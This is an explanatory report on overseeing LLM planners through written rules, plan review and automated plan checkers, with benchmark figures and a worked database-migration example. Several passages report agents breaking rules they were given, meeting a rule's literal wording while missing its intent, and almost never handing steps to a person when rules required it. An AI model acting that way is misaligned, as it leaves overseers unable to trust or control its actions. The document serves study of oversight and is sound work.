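# Human Oversight of LLM Planners Through Written Rules and Plan Review

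## How LLM planners work, how their plans fail, and where people can check them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to text in writing. Developers first used these models to build chatbots and writing tools, and now also use them to plan. An LLM planner takes a goal from a person and writes a sequence of steps towards it, which a software agent, a robot or another person then carries out. Programs that edit code, operate phones, arrange trips and run servers already use LLM planners.

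LLM planners sometimes write bad plans. A step may rely on a command that doesn't exist, or the steps may come in an order that cannot work, and an agent that acts on such a plan can do damage that nobody can undo. Human oversight means writing rules for the planner before it starts and checking the plans it produces. People who build and study these systems disagree about which method to rely on most. Some would put clear rules in the planner's input, while others would have ordinary software test every plan against rules. Others want a person to approve each plan before it runs, or would have a second AI model do most of the reviewing and refer uncertain cases to a person. Much of the disagreement is about what planners get wrong and how often reviewers notice.

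### From a goal to a plan

An LLM planner's input is one long text that usually contains the goal, the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools the agent can use (each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts) and some context, such as the contents of files or the results of earlier actions. The model then generates the plan piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Recent models write out their reasoning at length first, which helps a lot. But the process doesn't check whether a tool really has a certain option, or whether a file will still exist by step six, unless a developer adds that check.

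The model can write the whole plan before it acts. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a function from (Q, S, T) to (P, C). Q is the user's request, S is the developer's instructions, and T is the set of tools. P is the plan in words, and C is a chain of tool calls, each with the tool's name, its arguments and a reason for the call.

The model can also plan one step at a time. In the notation of *ReAcTree* (2025), the model generates the next action aₜ from the goal g and the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each a is a past action and each o is an observation of what the agent could see at that point. The best-known design of this kind is ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought, writes an action, receives the result, and repeats the cycle.

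Many agents mix the two. In the Plan & Execute design, as *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes it, a first stage breaks the task into subtasks and a ReAct-style agent works through each one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) lists options for the executor, the part that carries out the plan, from a loop that calls functions in order to a full agent with its own model. If the executor can choose its own actions, the structure of the software does not force the agent to follow its declared plan, according to *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026).

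The choice matters for oversight because an agent that plans one step at a time never produces a whole plan for a person to review. Unfortunately, whole plans also seem harder for models to get right. Sun and colleagues tested twelve models both ways. GPT-5 produced correct whole plans 74.5% of the time and correct next steps 77.4% of the time, while the older GPT-4o scored 19.5% and 57.6%. The gap also appeared when they compared the two modes on the same 300 underlying tasks. When they added irrelevant tools with similar descriptions to the list, GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps. Their explanation is that a planner that commits to every step at once has more chances to pick a wrong tool, and one wrong pick can spoil all the steps that follow.

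### What makes a plan valid

Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, have an exact definition of a plan that works. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) write a planning problem as ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain consists of a set F of facts that can be true or false and a set A of available actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment.

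Each action a has a precondition, pre(a), which is the set of facts that must be true before anyone can take it. It also has effects: add(a) is the set of facts the action makes true, and del(a) is the set it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ). Write s₀ for the initial state I, and sᵢ for the state after step i. The plan is valid if, for every step i from 1 to n,

- aᵢ belongs to A, so the action exists;
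- pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁, so everything the action needs is true in the state that the previous step left;
- sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ), so the new state is the old one minus what the action makes false, plus what it makes true;

and if G ⊆ sₙ, so that every fact in the goal is true at the end. (The sign ⊆ means "all of these are among".)

Suppose an agent must move a database to a new server and shut down the old one. Five facts are enough to describe the job. "Original" means that the old server is running with the data on it, "backup" that a backup file sits on the old server, "copy" that the data is on the new server, "checked" that someone or something has compared the copy with the original, and "gone" that the old server no longer exists. The initial state is {original} and the goal is {copy, checked, gone}. The agent has four actions:

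| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | original | backup | nothing |
| Copy across | backup | copy | nothing |
| Compare | original, copy | checked | nothing |
| Delete old server | original | gone | original, backup |

These actions form a valid plan in the order the table lists them. Suppose the planner instead writes: save a backup on the old server, run the backup tool with the option "--shrink" to make the file smaller, delete the old server, copy the backup across. The tool has no "--shrink" option.

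| Step | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | Works | original, backup |
| 2. Back up with "--shrink" | The action is not in A; the tool returns an error | original, backup |
| 3. Delete old server | Works | gone |
| 4. Copy across | Fails, because "backup" is no longer true | gone |

Step 2 is a hallucinated step, meaning that it relies on an action, option, object or fact that does not exist. It does no harm here, but the order of steps 3 and 4 does, because step 3 deletes the file that step 4 needs to copy. The whole plan is an example of an inconsistent plan, which is any plan that breaks a stated rule, misses the goal, or has steps that an agent cannot carry out in order.

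Step 3 passes every test when the agent takes it, because the old server is running and the agent can delete it. The formal fault appears only at step 4, after the data is gone.

The plan also lacks the comparison. If steps 3 and 4 were swapped and the invented option removed, every step would run, but the original data would be deleted without anyone confirming that the copy had arrived. This plan would be invalid only because the goal includes "checked". If the goal had been only "move the database and delete the old server", the same plan would be valid but still reckless. Validity always depends on what somebody wrote down. Plan checkers, the programs that run this kind of test automatically, have the same limit.

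### The kinds of error

The broadest of several attempts to classify agents' mistakes is a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, which sorts them by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory, and communication between agents. Most planning mistakes arise in reasoning. The agent can misread the goal, build a step on a wrong belief about the objects involved, or break the goal down badly by omitting steps, adding redundant ones or putting them in the wrong order. The execution mistakes in the survey include tools that don't exist or don't fit, and arguments that are wrong, missing or made up. The database plan has a made-up argument, steps in the wrong order and an omitted comparison.

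"Hallucination" is a loose word for these mistakes, some of which are just bad planning. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an action hallucinated only if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of what the agent has done, or what it can currently observe. Clicking a button that isn't on the screen is a hallucination by this definition, while opening the wrong page because the software is unfamiliar is an ordinary mistake. In one of their cases, an agent had to send messages about passwords to two colleagues. Its click to switch conversations failed and the screen still showed the first colleague, but the agent assumed the switch had worked and sent him the second colleague's password.

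To measure this, Zhang and colleagues saved agents' situations as text just before a risky decision, gave the text to various models, and had another model judge the next action. GPT-4o hallucinated in 33.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 29.0%. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of cases where the goal was impossible to reach, but in none where the trap was a pop-up. These rates don't carry over to ordinary work because the researchers chose moments that tend to trip agents up. The models are also now old, and the judge agreed with human labels only about 76% of the time.

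Sun and colleagues are more useful on how common each error is within a plan. They count six kinds, and one plan can contain several. For whole plans by GPT-5 and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were:

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood goal | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Incomplete plan | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Broken instruction or constraint | 16.4% | 24.4% |
| Faulty logic, including wrong order | 6.3% | 11.4% |
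| Misused tool | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Made-up fact or result | 3.8% | 5.3% |

The invented steps that give the topic its reputation are a fairly small part of this. The most common fault in both columns is a plan that breaks an instruction the planner had in front of it, which is an awkward finding for anyone who hopes that written instructions will be enough. (An AI judge scored the plans here too.)

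Results from the same benchmark suggest that some invented steps come from gaps in the task. Sun and colleagues deliberately made some tasks impossible, so the right answer was to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72% of the time when instructions contradicted each other, but only 16% when the researchers had removed a needed tool without saying so, and 19% when necessary information was missing. Models often filled such gaps with assumptions and carried on.

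Tracing a bad result back to the step that caused it is a separate, hard problem. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 693 records of agent runs, leaving out the easy ones, and asked thirteen models to name the first step responsible for a wrong answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the correct step in 41.1% of cases overall and 14.6% of cases where the fault lay in the use of a tool. Even the human annotators agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

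### How well models plan now

For a while, language models mostly failed when asked to plan. Early in 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that models of the GPT-3 generation produced valid plans about 3% of the time. In a second paper, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, which produced valid plans about 12% of the time on average. It did best on Blocksworld, a toy block-stacking problem, where it got 206 of 600 plans right when the prompt included one worked example. Of 50 people who tried one of the same problems, 39 succeeded.

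The models in that work used only actions that the prompt listed, so GPT-4's errors came almost entirely from how it combined them. When the researchers renamed the actions and facts, for example changing "pickup" to "attack", GPT-4's score without a worked example dropped from 210 of 600 to 1 of 600. Renaming would not affect a conventional planning program. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching familiar patterns.

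That conclusion no longer describes the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in the style of the International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every answer with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best conventional planner solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced with a random string.

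By October 2026, some planning puzzles had become too easy to distinguish the top models by success rate alone. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models to solve sliding-tile puzzles in a single response, without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached the goal by legal moves in all 960 of their trials. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, succeeded in 56.0%. Cheng and Ling split that figure into the two parts of validity, making only legal moves and reaching the goal. Of Haiku's plans, 96.6% contained only legal moves, but only 58.0% of those legal plans reached the goal (0.966 × 0.580 ≈ 0.560). Most of its failures were therefore legal plans that didn't reach the goal.

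Planning performance still depends heavily on the model and the task. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran two recent models on the same four sets of planning problems without outside help. Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 96% of each set, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%. GPT-6 Astra came first on *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which tests phone tasks, memory and tool use, with an overall score of about 77%. In *LiveGeo* (2026), no model got more than 9% of the multi-day itineraries fully right, partly because one incompatible stop makes a whole itinerary wrong. The leaders were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are not the strongest models of late 2026.

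Even very strong models often fail when the parts of a plan interact. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models railway puzzles in which several cars move at the same time over shared track. The model must lay all the track before anything moves. On the 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% at the first attempt and 59.5% within five. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% and 39.5%, and none of the other seven models got past 10%. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's first-attempt failures, 59% happened because cars got in each other's way or arrived at the wrong time or place. Weaker models more often failed to connect a car to its destination.

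Li and colleagues also looked at what happens after someone points out a fault, which is close to what a plan reviewer does. They showed GPT-6.1 Terra how its layout had failed and let it revise. Of 417 first revisions, 175 removed the fault it had been shown, but only 43 of those solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else. A reviewer who sends a plan back with one correction should probably read the whole new version, not just the corrected line.

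All of these tests have clear rules, but real servers and offices don't come with a list of preconditions. Still, the results suggest that someone reviewing a strong planner's work will mostly see sound plans, and that the flawed ones will tend to look fine when each line is read on its own.

### Where people can check

People have four points at which to step in, and the database plan looks different from each of them.

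The earliest point for human oversight is before planning. In rule injection, people write rules, such as "never delete a server until a comparison has confirmed the copy", and the developer places them in the planner's input. That rule addresses the most dangerous part of the plan, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand and the planner follows it.

In plan review, a person reads the finished plan before it runs and edits, approves or rejects it. This is the only point when the reviewer can see both the deletion and the copying in the plan while the data is still safe.

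In action approval, a person approves or refuses the agent's actions one at a time while it works. The reviewer would see the request to delete the old server by itself. Since that deletion is a normal part of a move, the reviewer would have to remember that nothing has been moved yet. With a purely step-by-step agent, though, action approval is a person's only chance to stop a mistake in progress.

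Finally, a person can review the agent's record and results after the run. Here the record would show a failed copy and a missing server, too late to save the database. But reviewing after the run can be sensible for work that is easy to undo, such as edits to a document with a saved history.

Software can also run checks at these points. An enforced rule, for example, is one that a separate program checks and can act on regardless of what the planner does. That program could block the deletion even if the planner had ignored the written version of the rule.

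### Measuring a reviewer

Two numbers measure how well any reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of flawed plans (or dangerous actions) that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound plans (or safe actions) that the reviewer rejects. A good reviewer has both a high detection rate and a low false rejection rate, since rejecting everything achieves only the first and approving everything achieves only the second.

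The number that companies can most easily collect is neither of these. It is the approval rate, the share of all plans that the reviewer lets through, and it says nothing about accuracy on its own. Suppose three people each review the same 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed and 90 are sound:

| Reviewer | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Approval rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
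|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Cleo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 90% | 0% | 11.1% |

Ana reviews plans perfectly and Cleo does more harm than good, yet they approve the same share of plans. If p is the share of plans that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false rejection rate, the approval rate is 1 − pd − (1 − p)f. Many different pairs of d and f give the same approval rate. Someone can tell Ana from Cleo only by knowing which plans were flawed, and in daily work usually nobody does, so researchers who study reviewers often plant the flaws themselves.

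Better planners make the problem worse in one respect. If only 10 of 1,000 plans are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 990 times. A careful reviewer who detects 90% of flawed plans and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones catches 9 of the 10 flawed plans but also rejects 99 sound ones, so only about one rejection in twelve is correct.

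## The case for giving the planner written rules

Supporters of rule injection argue that errors are easiest to prevent before a plan exists. A reviewer who catches a premature deletion fixes only that plan, and may have to catch the same mistake again next month. If an expert writes the rule "do not delete a source until you have verified its copy", it applies to every later plan, so less depends on a reviewer noticing one bad line among many good ones.

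The case for written rules is strongest if planners fail because they lack information. *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026) takes roughly this view of household tasks. It suggests that missing knowledge of how actions work limits its agents at least as much as weak reasoning does. That is plausible for office work too. A model can know a great deal about databases without knowing that one company's backup tool saves its files on the server it is backing up. A sentence in the prompt fixes that with little effort. The sentence helps much less if the model already knew this, or if reading it doesn't change the plan.

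### How a rule reaches the planner

Someone first has to collect the rules, by asking experts or going through past failures. *AgentGuard* (2026) analysed 461 records of coding agent failures, drew 461 findings from them, and merged these into 15 rules. If failures repeat that much, a short list could prevent many of them. But the failures came from tests with a few kinds of built-in trap, such as missing files and unsafe requests, so some of the repetition came from the test design.

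Rules are more useful to a planner when they are specific. "Be careful with deletions" doesn't identify a step the planner could add to its plan. A better rule is "Before deleting anything the plan has copied, compare the copy with the original; if the comparison fails, stop and ask," which includes both a check and what to do if it fails. The rules in *AgentGuard* include preconditions, exceptions and the evidence an agent needs before it proceeds. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), an account of one such system in use, reports that agents followed specific rules more reliably than general ones.

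Software then selects the rules that fit the task. The AgentGuard program, for example, identifies an instruction's category and loads only the rules for that category. The selected rules go into the planner's input, usually next to the developer's standing instructions. If the agent plans one step at a time, the rules can be added again before every action.

Finally, the rules may conflict with other parts of the input, such as a remembered example in which an agent deleted before copying. The developer can state in the prompt that the rules take precedence, or have software remove the conflicting example before the input reaches the model.

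### One rule and the database plan

In the flawed database plan, the agent deletes the old server before copying the backup across. In the notation used for that example, the rule about verifying copies adds one fact to the precondition of the deletion:

pre(Delete old server) = {original, checked}

Only the comparison makes "checked" true, and the comparison needs both "original" and "copy". A planner that follows the rule therefore has to copy, compare and delete in that order:

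| Step | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Back up | Unchanged |
| 2. Back up with "--shrink" | Unchanged, and still impossible |
| 3. Copy across | Now comes before the deletion |
| 4. Compare | New step |
| 5. Delete old server | Now comes last |

The rule prevents the fatal ordering and the missing comparison. It also protects against a carelessly written goal, because deleting without a comparison is now invalid even if the goal doesn't mention one. It doesn't prevent the invented option, because it concerns deletions and not which options a tool accepts. Preventing that would require another rule, perhaps "use only options that appear in the tool's help text".

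The new precondition also exists only in the text that the planner reads, so the old server will still accept a deletion command at any moment. Because "verified" is imprecise, a planner could confirm only that a file with the right name exists on the new server and count that as verification. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of problem in tests of coding agents, which sometimes satisfied the literal text of a rule but missed what its author meant.

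### RPMS, a planner with three tiers of rules

Yuan and colleagues tested rule injection in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of a household. The agent gets tasks such as "put a hot apple in the fridge" and chooses one action at a time. Actions have strict preconditions, and a failed action often returns only the words "Nothing happens". This can start a cycle in which the agent tries something impossible, learns little from the reply, forms a wrong belief about the room, and acts on that belief.

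Their system, RPMS, puts rules into the prompt before every action. It has three tiers:

| Tier | When it goes in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Always | If nothing happens, work out which precondition was missing |
| Domain | When it fits the type of goal | To examine an object under a lamp, pick up the object first |
| Environment | Always, within that simulation | Heating is a single action, so keep the object in hand |

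The active rules are R_U ∪ R_D(g) ∪ R_E, where g is the type of goal. The heating rule is an example of what an expert can add. In a real kitchen the apple goes inside the microwave, but in ALFWorld the agent must hold the apple while heating it, and a model relying on common sense gets this wrong.

RPMS also has a memory of 233 entries from practice tasks: 64 successes, 157 failures with lessons attached, and 12 action templates. A small program tracks where the agent is and what it is holding. The system drops any entry that doesn't match what the agent is holding, for example one that assumes the agent is holding something when its hand is empty. It then checks the remaining entries against the rules and deletes any that recommend a direct violation. If an entry might conflict with a rule, RPMS attaches a warning and leaves the judgement to the model.

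Yuan and colleagues switched the rules and the memory on and off to see which parts helped. They ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 134 new ALFWorld tasks, and GPT-4 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments scored out of 100.

| In the prompt | ALFWorld tasks solved | ScienceWorld average score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.8% | 44.9 |
| Memory only | 41.0% | 46.0 |
| Rules only | 50.7% | 51.3 |
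| Both | 59.7% | 54.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the rules. In ALFWorld, the agent with rules solved 36 tasks that the plain agent had failed and failed 16 that the plain agent had solved, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Letting rules override memory also helped. With both in the prompt and no way to settle conflicts between them, the agent succeeded on 47.8% of tasks, slightly fewer than with rules alone. The extra gain from memory is less certain, because Yuan and colleagues ran their significance test on a weaker version of the system, which scored 53.0%, and found no significant difference from rules alone.

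The full system also improved bigger models, raising Llama 3.1 70B from 72.4% to 88.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 86.6% to 98.5%. These models are old, and the best planners of late 2026 may need less help with everyday tasks such as using a microwave. The better reason to write rules is that planners could still need help with a company's private tools.

Rules also did some harm. On the 18 tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, the small model's successes fell from 10 to 6 when it had rules but no memory. Without rules or memory, all 86 failed runs ended because the agent used up its 50 steps. With rules alone, 27 ended that way and 39 ended early because of a wrong action. Failing early saves steps in a simulated kitchen, but on a live server a wrong action could be much worse than running out of steps.

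The agent broke a rule even in the successful run that Yuan and colleagues print in full. The prompt told it to verify preconditions before any action, but the agent began by trying to open a fridge it wasn't standing at. When nothing happened, it concluded that the fridge must already be open and tried to take an apple out. It recovered and finished in ten steps. Yuan and colleagues also warn that, because rules override memory, a wrong rule will mislead the agent repeatedly, in ways that may be hard to diagnose.

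### Turning a correction into a rule

Experts don't have to write every rule in advance. People correct agents all the time, but the corrections often don't last. Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HierarchiCraft*, watched ten people use agents for everyday tasks. When asked to book a hotel for July 4–12, the agent first chose July 9–12 and then, after a correction, July 4 to August 12. Even when an agent got the dates right, people doubted that it would do so next time.

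HierarchiCraft stores corrections outside the language model, in a library of methods for breaking tasks into subtasks. Each method has explicit preconditions. A user can choose a different breakdown, edit a step or describe a new method in ordinary words. The system turns the correction into a method that a conventional planning program can use in later plans, without retraining the model.

The ZORO system keeps its rules in plain language. A language model attaches the relevant rules to each step of a coding agent's plan, and the user leaves notes wherever a rule led to an unsatisfactory result. At the end of the session, a model proposes a new wording for each of those rules, which the user can accept, edit or reject. For instance, it might revise a rule about migrating existing data to name the folder where migration scripts belong.

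Ma and colleagues had twelve experienced programmers do two tasks each with this system. The programmers reused 56 rules from the first task in the second. Agents had misapplied 13 of these rules in the first task, but applied 12 of the 13 correctly after the rules were rewritten. This is a much better record than for the hotel dates, though some of the 12 might have gone right anyway, because the study had no comparison group and the two tasks were different.

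Longer-term evidence is limited. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* describes agents that share one growing instruction file. In 11 recorded sessions after new rules were added, nobody saw an agent repeat a mistake that a rule addressed. Reviewers also reported spending less time on mechanical faults and more on design. Eleven sessions is a small sample, and the study had no comparison group working without the rules.

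### Instruction files for coding agents

The largest real-world use of rule injection is in programming. Developers put a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project, and the coding agent loads it at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public projects have one. These files contain build commands and descriptions of the code as well as rules, so testing a whole file only partly tests the rules.

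*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Each agent worked with the developers' own instruction file, with a model-generated one, and with none. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant. Costs rose by roughly 20%.

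The instructions in the files changed how the agents worked but did not make them noticeably more successful. When a file mentioned uv, a program for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. Agents given the files also ran more tests and read more of the code.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, offers a reason. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri then looked at the near misses and found that the agents usually had the facts they needed about the project. They had introduced a bug or chosen the wrong design, and no sentence in the file would have fixed that. (With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.)

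One specific warning did seem to help. A project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran them all 2.44 times per attempt with that file, against 3.67 times without it. This is a small exploratory result, but it fits the idea that rules work when they supply a fact the agent lacks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lulla and colleagues (2026) found a different benefit, with agents taking 28.6% less time when they had an AGENTS.md file. The result on test runs may help explain that saving.

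These results are only weak evidence against the database rule, because the experiments mostly measured whether code passed its tests. A rule against deleting unverified data is meant to prevent a rare disaster, and preventing one would barely change an average success rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly says that an agent following a file doesn't show that the file is useful, but that narrow rules for preventing particular failures still have a plausible role.

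*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (2026) offers some support for written rules, according to the summary in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026). The only individual rules that improved performance were explicit prohibitions. However, randomly chosen rules did about as well as ones that people had carefully selected, which weakens the case for expert rules.

### Do planners follow the rules?

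The most obvious objection to written rules is that a model can read a rule and still break it. Broken instructions were the most common fault in the whole plans by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Sun and colleagues examined. Voria and colleagues wrote small programs to test whether agents' code changes in real projects complied with 2,053 instructions. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

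Those figures are rough because half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and about three in ten of the checking programs the researchers sampled didn't test the instruction properly. But even among instructions with at least five relevant changes, 86% were all or nothing. A developer should probably think less about the average compliance rate and more about which rules the agent never follows.

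Agents seem especially unlikely to follow rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with policies about AI-written code. Agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had helped. Without prompting, they never followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand a step to a person. This was partly because they hadn't read the rules, since they opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of those runs. Quoting the rule word for word raised disclosure to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but refusals stayed at 0% for three agents and reached 10% for the fourth, which ran GPT-5.5.

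The database rule adds a comparison and delays a deletion, so it is closer to the kind of rule that agents sometimes follow. It would be riskier to rely on the prompt alone for a rule to abandon the move and call an engineer.

Supporters can answer that loading a file once is a poor way to deliver a rule. Ma and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine programming tasks. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were only in AGENTS.md, 68% when the system attached them to steps of the plan, and 80% when the agent also had to submit proof before moving on. Compliance with rules about how to work, such as running a migration or asking before a risky step, rose from 35% in the weakest setup to 87% in the strongest.

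This is a good answer, though each condition had only one run per task and the strongest version used about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The last improvement also came from a program that blocked the agent from continuing, which is partly an enforced rule, so the fair comparison for rule injection alone is 51% against 68%.

### Long lists, clashes and old rules

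A long list of rules might also dilute the model's attention. One programmer whom Ma and colleagues interviewed complained that a bloated file made the agent apply rules where they didn't belong. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in how often an agent followed a target rule when the file ranged from 25 to 500 lines. The rule was deliberately trivial, however, and file length might matter more for a demanding one.

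Compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code within a session, so it may help to repeat important rules during long jobs, as RPMS does before each action, as well as shorten the file. Repetition increases token costs. RPMS adds 800–1,200 tokens of rules, memory and other material at each step. Including only the rules relevant to the task keeps that cost down and should also reduce misapplied rules.

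Rules can also contradict each other by accident. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page file containing two reasonable instructions. The first was that any code that might receive the same request twice must require a unique key from the sender, so that, for example, a customer wouldn't pay twice. The second was to implement exactly what each task asked. The instructions conflicted when a task called for such code but didn't mention a key.

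Three agents followed the task, but Codex CLI added the key, and its score on hidden tests dropped from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Its reading was defensible, since the file also said to choose the strictest interpretation of anything ambiguous. An order of priority would have helped, but the one in RPMS ranks rules above memories and wouldn't resolve a conflict between two rules. A person therefore still has to read the whole list and test it on tasks with known answers.

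Instruction files also grow by 226% on average over their lifetime, and older instructions are less likely to disappear, according to Chakrabarti (2026), whom Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi saw similar growth in a personal project, where the rule text tripled in six weeks to about 15,000 words.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with and without their fixes to see whether the fixes still mattered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. Only one of the three was a real test of a written rule, and each condition had three runs, so this is weak evidence that the rules were obsolete. But the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so retesting rules whenever the model changes is affordable, at least for failures that somebody can safely recreate. Retesting is also worth doing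 because an outdated rule can do harm. If the backups have moved, for example, a rule that names the old folder will send the agent to the wrong place.

### Errors nobody has imagined

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody writes a rule against an error they haven't thought of. A database expert would probably think of premature deletion but might not anticipate an invented option like "--shrink", because a planner could invent countless others.

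Writing rules in response to failures reduces the need to predict them, and developers already do this. In a 2026 survey by Cai and colleagues, 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct AI errors. But this method requires the error to happen at least once. That matters little when a file is badly named, but a company could lose its database before it has a rule to prevent the loss, unless the failure first happens in a test or somebody else has already recorded it.

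General rules can cover more errors than narrow ones. "Verify preconditions before any action" covers the invented option, the early deletion and many errors that nobody has listed, but the RPMS agent broke this rule with its first move. Agents follow narrow rules more reliably, and so far there is little sign that an expert can write a rule that is both broad and reliably followed.

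## The case for having software check plans against rules people write

A planner can break a rule it was given, and a tired reviewer can miss the violation. Some researchers therefore want people to state precisely what a plan must satisfy, and an ordinary program, rather than the planner or a reviewer, to check every plan against that statement. A program doesn't get tired, so it applies the same test no matter how many plans it checks.

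The program can check the plan before the agent starts or enforce the rules while the agent works. Either way, somebody has to translate each rule into a form the program can evaluate, and that step causes a lot of the trouble.

### Propose, check, revise

The best-known design of this kind is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They use the language model as a source of candidate plans and leave the judging to separate programs called critics. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, count it among the designs that give a planner outside support, since the model gets the critics' feedback and tries again. The loop works like this:

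1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. The critics test it. One might check that every step is possible, and another that the plan stays within a budget.
3. If a critic finds a fault, the software adds the complaint to the model's input and the model revises the plan.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes every critic or when the model has used up its attempts.

People work mostly outside this loop. Experts supply the domain model, which lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. Users state the goal. A language model can help draft the domain model, but a person has to confirm the draft, because every later plan check depends on it.

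Given the flawed database plan, a critic would report that the backup tool has no "--shrink" option and that step 4 needs a file that step 3 has deleted. The model could then drop the invented option and move the deletion to the end. The critics test the whole revised plan, which is useful because a revision that fixes one fault often still fails somewhere else, as in the railway puzzles of Li and colleagues. A person may not want to recheck a long plan after every revision, but a program can do it with very little computation.

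A critic is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks the rules it encodes. If all the critics are sound, every plan that leaves the loop satisfies those rules, however bad the model is at planning. But the loop may never produce a plan, since a weak model could keep proposing bad ones.

The title's claim that language models can't plan is out of date for the best models, but the argument for checking doesn't really depend on it. Strong planners still break instructions, and a planner that is usually right will rarely need a second round of planning and checking.

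Some of the better evidence that checks improve results comes from robotics. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an engineer writes each action's preconditions and effects. Software then tests every step the model proposes and blocks the impossible ones. A conventional planning program also takes over parts of the task when it has enough information. The system solved 99% of the 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, the simulation in which Yuan and colleagues tested RPMS. Success rose by an average of 60 percentage points across six language models, compared with the same models working alone.

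Byrd and colleagues also gave ten tasks to a real four-legged robot with an arm. The combined system completed all ten, the language model alone completed five, and the conventional planner alone completed three. Ten tasks is a small test, and some of the gain came from the conventional planner rather than the checks. Still, the researchers kept the model's prompt the same across conditions, so better instructions can't explain the difference.

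### The database rule as a formula

Preconditions and effects describe single actions. Many rules are about order, and for these researchers often use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The rule against deleting an unverified copy becomes

(not delete_old) until copy_verified

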